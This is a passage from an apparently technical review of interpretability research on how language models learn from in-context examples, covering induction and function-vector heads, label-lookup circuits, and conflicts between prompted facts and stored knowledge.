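They gave every head two scores. The induction score is how strongly a head attends to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one, in a repeated random sequence. The function-vector score is the effect in step 2 above. The top 2% of heads on each score were mostly different, and in seven models the two sets did not overlap. But the scores were correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

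Because of this correlation, ablating the best induction heads also removes some function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads lowered accuracy on prompts with demonstrations about as much as removing random heads did, while removing function-vector heads lowered it far more.

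Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. On that score, induction heads instead mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights, although the difference shrank as models grew. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from using "in-context learning" in two senses, and each kind of head matters more for one of them.

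The comparison favours function-vector heads on accuracy because Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their effect on answers to prompts with demonstrations, but chose induction heads for an attention pattern on random tokens. Testing on separate tasks reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. Their control also leaves out heads that score highly on both measures, and the two mechanisms may work together in those heads. During training, many function-vector heads began as induction heads, but no heads changed in the other direction.

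*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) divides the attention heads differently, using two scores. The recognition score is the size of a head's output along the directions that raise the logits of the labels. The learning score is the head's preference for the correct label over the others, divided by the recognition score. Suppose the directions for the labels "positive" and "negative" have length one and are at right angles. A head that adds 3 to both logits has a recognition score of 4.2 and a learning score of zero. A head that adds 1 to the correct label's logit and subtracts 1 from the other scores 1.4 on both measures.

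In Llama-3-8B, removing the top 3% of recognition heads cut the share of answers that matched one of the prompt's labels, whether correct or not, from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top learning heads reduced that share by only about 10% but lowered accuracy by about 30%. Induction heads overlapped mainly with the recognition heads, and removing either group had a similar effect. Yang and colleagues infer that induction heads mostly help the model identify the set of possible labels.

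Yang and colleagues define these abilities slightly differently from Pan and colleagues. For Pan and colleagues, a model that uses the ordinary meaning of "negative" to label a complaint is only recognising the task. Under the scores of Yang and colleagues, a head that does this would count as a learning head. The learning heads attend mostly to the final input, which is consistent with their using the ordinary meanings of labels. But they can't rely only on those meanings, because removing these heads also lowered accuracy when the labels were arbitrary.

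The recognition heads are also less general than their name suggests. When Yang and colleagues replaced the label words with arbitrary tokens, removing these heads had little effect. If the heads could identify any set of labels, removing them should have had a larger effect.

### How Gemma-2 combines its examples

The function-vector heads collect task information at the end of the prompt, but the extraction procedure doesn't show how the examples produce that information. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, traced this process in Gemma-2 2B, Google's open model with about two billion weights. They used five tasks on which the model scored at least 88%: copying a word, capitalising it, putting a verb into the past tense, naming a country's capital and naming an athlete's sport.

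They treated each input and output in the prompt as a node and the attention from one to another as a connection. To cut a connection, they replaced the keys and values that the later position reads from the earlier one with those from a prompt of random words. All other connections to the earlier position stayed intact.

The simplest circuit processes the examples in parallel. Each output receives information from its own input, and the final position receives information from all the outputs and the last input. With every other connection cut, the model kept at least 85% of its accuracy on three tasks but less than 60% on capitalisation and capitals. Adding connections between the examples, mostly from each input to the next input and from each output to the next output, raised every task to at least 90% with ten examples. The same circuits also reached that level in the versions of Gemma-2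 with 9 and 27 billion weights.

In the 2B model, information passes between the examples mostly in the lower half of the layers. The results then move to the final position in the middle and upper layers, largely through function-vector heads. Bakalova and colleagues call the two stages contextualisation and aggregation.

To find out what the connections carry, they substituted activations from other prompts. Accuracy held up when the final position received the outputs of different but valid country-capital pairs, so that position needs information about the task, not the particular cities. With mismatched pairs, such as France with London, accuracy collapsed in four of the five tasks. In the fifth, which paired athletes with sports, the model kept over 90% of its accuracy. For that task, it is enough to know that the inputs are athletes and the outputs are sports. This is recognition in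 Pan and colleagues' sense, and it causally explains at least one case in which wrong labels do little harm.

The connections between examples also carry different information in different tasks. In the capitals task, they carry information to later examples that the inputs are countries and the outputs are cities. In the capitalisation task with three examples, they also carry some information about the rule. In the past-tense and sports tasks, corrupting the connections between inputs caused no statistically significant loss.

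Contextualisation matters most when examples are ambiguous. The past tense of "put" is also "put", so "put -> put" could be an example of either forming the past tense or copying. With seven such verbs among ten examples, the full model scored 95%, while the parallel circuit fell from 93% on ordinary prompts to 56%. In the Bayesian calculation, an ambiguous example has a likelihood ratio of one, so it favours neither task, while "walk -> walked" rules out copying. The parallel circuit behaves more as if each ambiguous example were evidence for copying.

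The clear examples resolved the ambiguity. Replacing their activations sharply lowered accuracy, even when the new activations came from a prompt with only clear examples, while replacing those of the ambiguous examples made little difference. A clear example must therefore pick up information from the ambiguous ones around it before it can outweigh them.

All five tasks use familiar rules, so the experiments show how Gemma-2 recognises a task, but not whether it learns an arbitrary mapping the same way.

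### Schemas and bindings

Kim (2025), in *Task Schema and Binding*, claims to have separated the two abilities inside the model. A schema is the type of task, such as matching names to sports, and a binding is a particular pair, such as Tim with basketball. Kim tested nine models, with 370 million to 13 billion weights, and reports that schemas transfer between prompts 100% of the time and bindings 62%.

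To test the schema, Kim copied a late MLP's output at the final token from a prompt pairing names with foods into one pairing names with sports. This shifted the model's probabilities towards food words in every trial. To test the binding, Kim used two prompts about sports, one pairing Tim with basketball and the other pairing him with tennis. Copying the whole residual stream after layer 22 of 24 in OPT-1.3B from the first prompt into the second made "basketball" the top answer in 62% of trials.

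The two percentages measure different things. A rise in the total probability of food words from 5% to 30% counts as a shift towards food even though the model would still usually name a sport, whereas the binding test requires one exact word to rank first. The binding figure also depends on how often the first prompt produced "basketball", because copying activations can't transfer an answer that the model hadn't reached.

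The patches don't isolate separate pathways either, because copying the whole residual stream also copies the outputs of the late MLPs that supposedly hold the schema. Kim claims a double dissociation, which would require one intervention that changes the schema but not the binding and another that does the reverse, with the same measurements for both. The two prompts in the binding test share a schema, so the test can't show whether the patch would change the schema if they differed.

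At such a late stage, a vector may also raise the logits of food words directly, without representing a task. The experiments do show that late MLP outputs carry information about the answer's category. Copying these outputs from another prompt about sports preserved 113.8% of the demonstrations' effect on average, compared with 0.9% when they came from a prompt in a different category.

Kim also argues that bindings fail because the model attends to the wrong example, rather than because pretraining favours another answer. The evidence is 11 failures in OPT-1.3B. The model gave the answer from another demonstration in eight of them, and never gave the answer it preferred without demonstrations. Kim calls the eight cases recency bias, but the definition counts an answer copied from any other demonstration, however early. The paper also contradicts itself on whether bindings succeed more often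 when pretraining favours them. One passage gives a success rate of 83.3% for favoured pairs and 41.7% for the others, and another passage reverses the figures.

### When the examples disagree

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, studied two tasks on which a model relying on pretraining alone scores at chance. In one, the model must work out from solved sums which arithmetic operation an unfamiliar symbol stands for. In the other, it learns invented words for real things, such as "blimontar glemorax" for a red hat. The researchers changed one demonstration to follow a different rule and tested two Qwen3 and two Llama models with up to eight demonstrations.

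One wrong example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by as much as 58. In the arithmetic task, when the wrong example turned a correct answer into a wrong one, Qwen3-4B had applied that example's rule 81% of the time.

The bad example would barely affect a Bayesian predictor that allowed for mistakes. Suppose each demonstration has a 5% chance of following the wrong rule. Each one then favours the rule it fits by 19 to 1. If seven demonstrations fit one rule and one fits the other, the odds are $19^6$, or about 47 million, to 1 in favour of the majority rule.

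These results probably differ from the random-label results of Min and colleagues because pretraining can contribute more to some tasks than to others. A model that learned to recognise complaints in pretraining can label one correctly even when the prompt contains examples with wrong labels, but it could not have learned in pretraining which operation an invented symbol stands for.

Jiao and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations and found traces of both rules from the early and middle layers onwards. When they decoded the residual stream at each layer as if it were the model's final output, a clear preference appeared only in the late layers. In their illustration, the latest layer gave the correct operation a probability of 0.53 with clean examples. With one bad example, this fell to 0.39, and the probability of the wrong operation rose from zero to 0.22.

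They then looked for the attention heads responsible. The heads they call vulnerability heads, mostly in early and middle layers, attend heavily to one position in the list of examples, and their output changes sharply if the example there is wrong. Susceptible heads are mostly in late layers, and their output favours the correct rule much less when one example is wrong. Removing eight vulnerability heads from Llama-3.2-3B raised its accuracy on the corrupted prompts by 11%, and removing five susceptible heads from Qwen3-0.6B raised it by 10%. These are relative gains, so an accuracy of 50% would rise to about 55%.

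Removing random heads slightly lowered accuracy in all four models, which supports a causal role for the selected heads. But the gain from removing the selected heads varied widely. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing five vulnerability heads instead of eight had no effect, and in Qwen3-4B no choice of heads improved accuracy by more than 2%.

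## A circuit that looks up labels, and how word meaning competes with it

The five tasks that Bakalova and colleagues traced in Gemma-2 all use rules the model had already learned. Gao and Gao traced how models handle arbitrary labels, where the mapping can come only from the prompt. They studied Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which are all base models, meaning they have had no instruction training. Each prompt has up to twelve demonstrations from two classes and ends with an unlabelled sentence, the query. Some prompts look like the reviews labelled "foo" and "bar". In others, the sentences are also made up of invented words, and the word endings "-om" and "-ak" mark the two classes.

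*Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) had already outlined part of such a circuit, in which the model encodes each sentence and then merges the encoding into the label token that follows it. Gao and Gao also describe what information ends up at the label token, how later layers use it, and what prevents those layers from using it when no label repeats.

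### From the demonstrations to the answer

The review prompt ends with "I asked for my money back" and an arrow. Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, produces the answer as follows.

1. Each label token starts out with only its own identity, such as "bar". About twenty heads in layers 10 to 23 attend from the label back to its sentence and add the sentence's class to the residual stream at the label. That position now holds both "bar" and "complaint".
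2. At the final arrow, two heads in layers 22 and 23 write the class of the query, which is also a complaint.
3. About ninety heads in the upper layers, called readers, compare the query's class with the class stored at each label. They attend more to the labels that followed complaints, and copy "bar" to the arrow.
4. Heads and MLPs in the last six layers turn much of what the readers copied into a higher logit for "bar".
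5. About two dozen heads in layers 22 to 34, called brakes, push against whichever label came last.

A reader is in effect an induction head that matches classes instead of tokens, so the query doesn't need to share any words with the earlier complaints. Most steps take many heads, because no head in Qwen3-4B directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer.

Gao and Gao replaced the outputs of the two heads in step 2 with those from a prompt whose query belonged to the other class. This alone produced 40% of the change in the answer. The heads' outputs are almost unrelated to the class direction stored at the labels (the cosine between the two is 0.07, where 1 would mean the same direction). The match still works because a reader multiplies the two vectors by different learned matrices before comparing them. About 64% of the two heads' output lies in the directions that affect the readers'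 matching, compared with 4% for a random set of directions.

The readers' attention scores rise by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first label to the last, and the brakes offset this bias. Ablating all 24 brakes nearly triples the margin but makes the model favour whichever label came last. With the brakes in place, the order of the demonstrations makes no difference on average, though it still changes the margin by more than a nat on half the prompts.

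### Separating a label from its key

If the account is right, the stored class should affect the readers through the keys, which determine where they attend, and the label's identity should affect them through the values they copy. Gao and Gao tested this by changing one of the two at a time.

They swapped the labels "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, which reverses the right answer. Copying the label tokens' keys and values from the swapped prompt at every layer reproduced the change in the margin exactly. But this would happen in any transformer, even an untrained one, because the two prompts differ only at those tokens, so every other position receives exactly what it would have received in the swapped prompt. The informative result is that copying only the values, and only in layers 21 to 29, reproduced 86% of the change.

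To change the class of one demonstration, they replaced its sentence with one from the other class but kept the label, so that "foo" might now follow a complaint. The table shows the change in Qwen3-4B's margin, in nats, and how much of that change passed through the eight readers with the sharpest attention.

| Change to the prompt | Whole effect | Through the eight readers' values | Through their keys |
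|---|---|---|---|
| Labels exchanged | −7.18 | −2.16 | +0.56 |
| One sentence replaced | −2.87 | +0.10 | −0.55 |

Replacing the sentence with another of the same class and length moved the margin by only 0.08 nats, so the margin depends on the sentence's class rather than its particular wording. The same measurement gives opposite results for the two changes, which is the double dissociation that Kim's experiments lacked. Gao and Gao also report that the label tokens' keys in layers 21 to 29 carry 2.35 of the 2.87 nats, but their appendix gives that figure for keys and values together, so the eight readers are the cleaner evidence.

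Llama-3.2-3B also stores the class in its middle layers, but replacing a sentence changed its margin by only 0.23 nats. Gao and Gao write that effects differ between models by up to a factor of three. Here the factor is about twelve, although the two figures come from different numbers of prompts.

Replacing a sentence also makes one demonstration in six contradict the rest, which is the kind of conflict that Jiao and colleagues studied. A loss of 2.87 nats divides the odds of the correct label by about 18. A Bayesian predictor set to assume that 5% of demonstrations are wrong would divide the odds by 361, but it would start from far higher odds than Qwen3-4B does.

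### A gate that opens when a label repeats

The model gives the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60 to 80% with two, and 96% with six. Accuracy depends on whether labels repeat anywhere in the prompt. The model can retrieve a label that appears only once if the other labels repeat.

The attention sink explains how repetition can have this effect. Suppose $n$ of the $N$ labels in a prompt match the query's class. Set a reader's score for the other labels to zero, let $L$ be its score for a matching label, and let $c$ stand for the combined weight of the sink and the rest of the prompt. The share of attention that goes to matching labels is then

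$$m=\frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L}+(N-n)+c}$$

Suppose a prompt has four labels, two of which match, and $L$ is 2. If the sink has a score of 5 and tokens other than the sink and the labels get no attention, $c$ is 148 and the matching labels get 9% of the attention. If the sink's score falls to 2, their share rises to 61%. A change in the sink's score can therefore greatly strengthen or weaken the lookup without changing how well the classes match.

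The signal that changes it starts in layers 1 to 9, where sixteen heads attend from each label to earlier copies of the same label. Heads in layers 20 to 23 then average the result over all the labels and write the average at the arrow, along a single direction that Gao and Gao call the gate. The activation along this direction is about +18 when labels repeat and −21 when no label repeats.

They steered the model by adding this direction, at its natural strength, on prompts in which no label repeated. In three readers they examined closely, the sink's score fell by 1.75, 3.25 and 3.65 nats relative to the matching labels, while random directions of the same size changed it by at most 0.2 nats. The readers' scores for matching labels rose by less than half a nat relative to non-matching labels. The gate therefore mostly controls whether the model uses the demonstrations, and has much less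 effect on which label it selects.

Steering also changes the answer. With the sixteen early heads ablated, adding the gate direction raised the margin on these prompts by 0.58 nats, or by 0.90 at double strength. In one reader, the share of attention on the sink fell from 91% to 37%. Removing the direction only from the queries of twenty readers reduced the two gains to 0.43 and 0.61. So only a quarter to a third of the gate's effect passes through these queries, as the account proposes, and further searches did not find how the rest reaches the answer.

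The source of the signal is also uncertain. In one experiment, ablating the sixteen early heads lowered the gate activation on prompts with repeated labels from +18 to about zero. In a later experiment, it fell only to +13. Even the larger drop is about half of what is needed to reach −21, so something else must contribute.

In Wang and Sato's two-layer formula, a pair that appears once in the prompt has the same influence as one that appears a hundred times. The gate is one way a larger model departs from that formula. A repeated label, unlike a list of words that each occur once, is some evidence that the prompt uses a consistent code.

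### Growing a gate in a small transformer

A model that always copied the matching label would do well on every consistent prompt, so it isn't obvious why pretraining should produce a gate. To find out, Gao and Gao trained transformers with 3.4 million weights on an artificial version of the task. Each sentence consisted of three words that shared exactly one hidden class, and the labels changed with every prompt.

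Three of the models were trained on a mixture of prompts with and without repeated labels, and three only on prompts with repeats. All six learned the task, with margins near 10 nats, and developed recognisable versions of the storing and reading steps, but none developed a gate. Copying the matching label always gave the right answer in this training data, so a gate could only have hurt performance.

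The researchers then changed the prompts without repeats so that the correct answer was a random label from outside the prompt, which made copying always wrong unless some label repeated. Four of five models learned this version, and each gave a margin of about 9 nats with repeats and about 2 without. Their activations at the arrow differed between the two kinds of prompt along a consistent direction. In one model, steering along this direction lowered the margin with repeats from 9.0 to 1.1 and raised the margin without repeats from 2.3 to 8.0. Steering by the same amount along a random direction gave 5.8 and 1.8. Steering along the original direction had only one of these effects in two of the other models, and did little in the fourth.

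The lower margin without repeats is expected, because training penalised copying there. The more informative result is that the models lowered the margin with a direction like the one in Qwen3-4B. The explanation applies to pretrained models only by analogy, because Gao and Gao could not vary the text that Qwen3-4B learned from, though ordinary text does contain many lists in which one word follows another without any code connecting them.

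### Real words as labels

When the labels are real words, such as "animal" and "food", their meaning also affects the answer. Gao and Gao call the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations $R$ and the part that follows word meaning $P$. They calculate both from the margin with natural labels, $M_{\text{nat}}$, and the margin with the two words exchanged, $M_{\text{ex}}$:

$$R=\frac{M_{\text{nat}}+M_{\text{ex}}}{2},\qquad P=\frac{M_{\text{nat}}-M_{\text{ex}}}{2}$$

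In Qwen3-4B, margins of 5.40 and 0.35 nats give an $R$ of about 2.87 and a $P$ of about 2.52. $R$ alone would make the label implied by the demonstrations 18 times as likely as the other, and $P$ alone would favour the ordinary label by 12 to 1. $R$ and $P$ are also similar in size in SmolLM3 and Llama.

Any two margins have a half-sum and a half-difference, so this arithmetic can't show that the model computes the two parts separately. Gao and Gao use interventions to argue that the lookup circuit carries $R$ and that $P$ lies outside it.

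The evidence for $R$ is strong. They kept 189 identified heads at the final arrow and replaced the output of every other head there with its output on another prompt. In Qwen3-4B, $R$ fell by only 0.16 of its 2.87 nats. When they instead kept 189 random heads from the same layers, $R$ disappeared entirely. They needed more heads than they had expected. The heads they had identified with arbitrary labels preserved only about a quarter of $R$, and the final set includes another 110. They had predicted that a search of the last eight layers would find at most ten of these, but it found 37. Most of the added heads do the same jobs as the original ones. Apparently many more heads can raise the logit of a word like "animal" than that of an arbitrary token.

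The evidence about $P$ is weaker. Ablating the MLPs outside the last layers reduced Qwen3-4B's margin by 3.8 nats with natural labels (from 5.40) and by 1.1 with arbitrary ones (from 1.62). Gao and Gao take the difference as a sign that word meaning depends on those MLPs. But both drops are about 70% of the full margin, so the ablation may have damaged both kinds of prediction in the same proportion.

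In all three models, removing the late heads outside the identified set raised $P$ by about 2 nats. Those heads evidently suppress word meaning, much as the brakes suppress the most recent label.

### Words that the demonstrations never use

$P$ compares two labels that both appear in the prompt. Word meaning does far less to raise the probability of a word that doesn't appear there. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) gave models eight descriptions of animals labelled with five nonsense words, followed by a description of a dog. Four models assigned the nonsense words a combined 42 to 67% of the probability, and "dog" less than 0.2%.

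Liu argues that this contradicts the Bayesian account of Xie and colleagues, because varied nonsense should give a Bayesian predictor no information. But the labels do carry information about which words to expect, so a Bayesian predictor that considered the hypothesis "every answer comes from this short list" would also assign more probability to the words on the list.

Demonstrations can also override word meaning completely when they all have the same label. After eight demonstrations labelled "cat", six models with 0.8 to 8 billion weights preferred "dog" for a description of a dog at most 12% of the time, compared with 51 to 86% after balanced demonstrations. Qwen3-8B still preferred "dog" 42% of the time when seven of the eight labels were "cat", but 0% of the time when all eight were.

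Liu also decoded the residual stream of Llama-3.2-1B layer by layer. In layers 9 to 11, "dog" ranked above "cat" almost every time, and by layer 14 it never did. Liu concludes that the model works out the correct answer and then overrides it. But all these test items described dogs, so a constant preference for the word "dog" in the middle layers would produce the same pattern. The model's final accuracy with balanced demonstrations was also only 49%, so it is a doubtful example of a model that has solved the task.

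A patching experiment gives better evidence that the late layers matter. In Pythia-1B, Liu copied the attention outputs of three layers from a run with correct labels into the run with identical labels. This raised the probability of "dog" from 0.05 to 0.43, almost as high as in the run with correct labels.

### From 0.6 to 8 billion weights

Wei and colleagues found that only large models follow exchanged labels. Gao and Gao repeated the comparison in four sizes of Qwen3. They also ablated attention heads in the upper layers one at a time to find those whose removal raises $P$. The last two columns give the number of such heads and the sum of their individual effects.

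| Weights | Natural labels | Exchanged labels | R | P | P/R | Heads that hold P down | Summed effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.03 | 23 of 288 | 1.73 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | +0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.92 | 24 of 288 | 2.06 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | +0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.88 | 54 of 640 | 3.61 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | +1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 0.73 | 74 of 640 | 4.03 |

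The exchanged margin, $R-P$, rises with model size because $R$ grows faster than $P$. The smallest model is evenly split between the exchanged label and the ordinary one, while the largest favours the exchanged label by almost 3 to 1. All four models have readers, brakes and a gate, so following exchanged labels needs no new component across this range of sizes. A small model can have an ability that looks absent because the pull of word meaning offsets it.

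Gao and Gao attribute part of the rise in the exchanged margin to the heads that suppress word meaning, whose combined effect rises with it. The table supports this less than it seems to, because the two larger models have more heads to test. The share of heads that suppress $P$ stays near 8% in the three smaller models and reaches 12% in the largest. Their summed effect is 1.6 times $P$ in the smallest model and 1.4 times $P$ in the largest. The readers' summed effect also rises with each increase in model size, and four models are too few to show which of these changes causes the others.

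The gate's effect shows no steady trend with model size. Adding the gate at natural strength to prompts without repeated labels raised the margin by 1.75 nats in the smallest model, 0.95 in the next and 1.11 in the largest. In the model with 4 billion weights, the effect was clear only at double strength.

### After instruction tuning

The instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B has the same architecture as the base model, so Gao and Gao could test the same 189 heads in it. $R$ rose to 7.30 nats and $P$ to 6.75, both more than 2.5 times their values in the base model. They had predicted that only $P$ would grow. The ratio $P/R$ rose only slightly, from 0.88 to 0.92, and the exchanged margin was still only about 0.55 nats, or odds of 1.7 to 1.

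The growth seems specific to labels that are real words. A general increase in confidence would multiply every margin by the same factor, including those for arbitrary labels. But replacing the output of every head at the arrow caused a drop of 0.60 nats for symbol labels in the tuned model, compared with 0.69 in the base model.

Keeping only the 189 heads preserved 79% of $R$, so the circuit remains largely intact after instruction tuning. The same test casts doubt on the claim that $P$ lies outside the circuit. $P$ did not fall when only those heads were kept, but it lost 5.98 of its 6.75 nats when 189 random heads were kept instead, so some of the identified heads must be essential to the pull of word meaning. These are most likely the heads that bring the query's class to the arrow. The meaning of "food" can favour that label only once the information that the query concerns food has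 reached the arrow, and only attention can move it there. $R$ and $P$ probably share this step and separate later.

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) found a similar balance in another instruction-tuned model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After eight demonstrations with swapped sentiment labels, it gave the swapped label about 52% of the time on two sets of film reviews. The prompts also told the model to classify the sentiment as POS or NEG, which probably made it more likely to use the labels' ordinary meanings.

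Krishna Kumar nevertheless concludes that models with 1 to 12 billion weights cannot override the meanings of labels, mainly because their "semantic override rate" was exactly zero. This rate counts answers that match both the true label and the exchanged one. Those two labels always differ, so no answer can match both, and the rate would be zero even for a model that followed the demonstrations perfectly.

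### Where the lookup fails

Some classes never work as keys, however many demonstrations the prompt contains. Qwen3-4B could not learn to label words by whether they had an odd or even number of letters, by their third letter, or by rules about digits. Gao and Gao found no linear trace of any of these classes at the arrow. When they wrote a class direction into the matching labels and the query by hand, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. The later steps can therefore use a key that the early layers fail to supply. But the experimenters had to work out which labels matched, so the result doesn't show that the model was close to solving the task.

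*Legible Failures* (2026) separates errors of this kind from those in which the activations contain the right pairing but the model doesn't use it. Across 16 public models, a linear decoder could on average recover the correct pairing when the model answered wrongly. Comparing the decoder's answer with the model's helped detect errors, and pushing the activations towards the decoder's answer could correct some of them. If the model followed a rule about letters, the activations would contain no pairing for the decoder to recover.

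The attention formula fails on longer prompts. With two fitted constants per head, it predicted the share of attention on matching labels to within 0.1 for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen3-4B and 124 of 125 in Llama, on prompts with twelve demonstrations. It was also fairly accurate on prompts with one label per class. With eighteen demonstrations, it overestimated the share for more than 90% of heads. One reader gave its matching labels 18% of its attention when there were six and 19% when there were nine. Its share on the sink barely changed, so its score for each matching label must have fallen by about 0.35 nats relative to the sink. Gao and Gao can't yet explain why the scores adjust in this way.

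They also expected fine-tuning on prompts with many demonstrations to strengthen the brakes. After 400 training steps, the brakes were unchanged, but the model depended about three times as much on the readers as before.

The three base models share the general scheme but differ in how they carry it out.

| | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a class change that passes through twenty readers | 60% | all | 45% |
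| Route from those readers to the answer | partly through later heads and MLPs | partly through later heads and MLPs | no later relay found |
| Heads that encode the query's class | two carry 40% | spread over many | spread over many |

Llama's gate is also much weaker. When no label repeats, Llama still answers with a label on 67% of prompts, compared with 10% for Qwen3-4B. Ablating the heads that score highly as induction heads raises Llama's margin by about a nat, because those heads keep some of its readers attending to the sink. Ablating the heads that detect repeated labels lowers the margin in Qwen3-4B when labels repeat, but raises the average margin in SmolLM3 by 0.90 nats.

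Size alone doesn't determine whether a model has the circuit. Qwen3 has it at 0.6 billion weights, but OLMo-2 1B never developed the class-matching step, even after four trillion training tokens. OLMo-2 7B began copying repeated labels, and holding back when none repeats, before it began matching by class.

These findings all concern two-class labelling of short sentences. Gao and Gao did not study long tasks, instructions, or prompts in which the model must distinguish many classes, and the largest model they tested has eight billion weights.

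### Whether Kim measured the same competition

In Qwen3-4B, the meaning of the labels shifts the margin by 2.5 nats. Kim attributes none of OPT-1.3B's 11 failures to prior knowledge. Both results can hold because the first measures a margin and the second counts errors.

Kim attributes a wrong answer to the prior only when the model ranks that answer first without demonstrations. But pretraining can also decide the outcome when the wrong answer is not the one ranked first. In this invented example, each source adds to the logits of three possible answers.

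| Answer | From the demonstrations | From pretraining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| One from another demonstration | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| The model's first choice without demonstrations | −5 | 5 | 0 |

The model gives the answer from the other demonstration, which counts as a recency error under Kim's definition. Without pretraining's contribution, the model would have preferred the correct answer by a wide margin. The 4 nats that pretraining added would show up in a measurement of that margin, but not in a count of errors.

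Kim's tasks also gave the prior little opportunity to cause errors. They include naming a country's capital and giving the opposite of a word, where pretraining favours the correct answer. In Gao and Gao's exchanged-label prompts, pretraining always works against the correct answer. Zero in 11 failures is also compatible with a true rate as high as 24%, at the 95% confidence level.

Another of Kim's results fits a competing prior better. When Kim tried to replace "tennis" with "basketball" by copying activations, the transfer failed more often if the answer being replaced started with a high probability. That starting probability was the best predictor of success, with more than twice the importance of the next one. Kim calls it the target's prior, but the prompt being patched already contained demonstrations in favour of tennis, so it may combine what the model learned about Tim from the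 prompt with what it learned about sports in pretraining.

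## Facts in the prompt against facts in the weights

Swapping the labels "good" and "bad" makes a prompt contradict the meanings of two words. A prompt can also contradict a fact that the model learned in pretraining, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) creates such conflicts with prompts like "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:".

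A model may repeat the answer in the prompt, London, or recall the one in its weights, Warsaw. It may also judge which source the question calls for. London is right if the user is discussing a novel with an invented map of Europe, but a user booking a flight needs Warsaw. A single answer can't show that the model is making this judgement, since a model that only repeats the prompt would also answer London. Evidence of judgement would be an answer that changes when the appropriate source changes.

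Negation is an easy way to test whether a model is just repeating a word from the prompt, because a prompt saying that Poland's capital "is not London" gives no support to London. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) reports this test on the Pythia models. When "not" was added to the prompt, the model with 160 million weights still preferred the city named there to the real capital about as often as before. For the model with 12 billion weights, the share of prompts on which it preferred the named city fell by 42 percentage points.

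The prompt and the weights can also conflict only if the weights store the relevant fact. When the prompt contained no false statement, GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights named none of the book authors that Fouilhé and colleagues asked about. When one of these models repeats a false author from the prompt, it isn't overriding a stored answer.

### Recalling and copying

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced factual recall in a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights and in GPT-J, which has six billion. It used prompts that the models completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple).

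1. Early layers enrich the subject. At the last token of "Beats Music", MLPs add information about the company to the residual stream. In the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 words that this vector favours most are words that Wikipedia associates with the subject. Cancelling the early MLPs cut that share by about 88%, while cancelling attention cut it by less than 30%.
2. The relation, "is owned by", reaches the final position.
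3. Later attention heads at the final position attend to the enriched subject and extract the attribute that fits the relation.

In the middle and upper layers, blocking attention from the final position to the subject lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. For 68% of the prompts, at least one attention layer in GPT-2 wrote a vector whose top word was the answer. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the heads do more than pass it on. They also store some facts themselves. In 30% of GPT-2's extractions, the weights of a single head linked the subject to the answer. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a head that turns countries into capitals even when its only input is the country's starting vector.

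A model can copy a stated fact without having stored a link between Poland and London. If the prompt ends by repeating its first sentence up to the word "is", an induction head can match the repeated words and copy "London". If a question comes between the statement and the answer, the text before the answer no longer matches the text before "London", so the heads presumably have to find the city by its role in the sentence.

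*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) examined where the two routes meet. The researchers used prompts of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They decoded the residual stream of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, as if each layer were the last. In the early layers, the logit of "Google" was highest at the word "Google", and the logit of "Apple" was highest at the subject, "iPhone". In the later layers, both were highest at the final position, where a clear gap between them opened after the fifth layer. Attention layers contributed more to this gap than MLPs. The model favored the answer stated in the prompt on 96% of prompts.

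The early signal for "Apple" may come from product names that contain the maker's name, rather than from recall. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues reproduced the study in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) and found that over half of the prompts concerned vehicles or electronics. Most of those products had names that began with the maker's, such as "Microsoft Office 2007". On other topics, the correct answer had no strong signal at the subject. The evidence for where the two answers meet is stronger, since Fouilhé and colleagues also found that these answers separate clearly only in the second half of the network, in every model family they tested.

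### Heads that favour one answer

Yu and colleagues measured how much each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B directly contributes to the difference between the two cities' logits. They picked a "memory head" in layer 15 that favours the capital learned in pretraining and an "in-context head" in layer 19 that favours the one stated in the prompt. They then multiplied each of these two heads' values by a constant and tested the model on 62,992 prompts.

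Without intervention, the model gave the city stated in the prompt 26% of the time and the one stored in its weights 43%. Multiplying the memory head's values by −0.7 changed these figures to 86% and 4%. Shifting the model toward the stored answer was much harder, and strengthening the memory head raised stored answers only to about 50%.

A multiplier of −0.7 reverses the head's output and scales it to 70% of its usual size. If the head normally adds 2 nats to Warsaw, removing it takes away those 2 nats, and reversing it subtracts another 1.4. The experiment therefore measures how far one head can push the answer, which may be much further than it normally does. The head also seems to specialise in places, since the words it promotes most are largely geographical. When Yu and colleagues applied the same settings to facts from other domains, the model gave both the answer stated in the prompt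 and the one stored in its weights less often.

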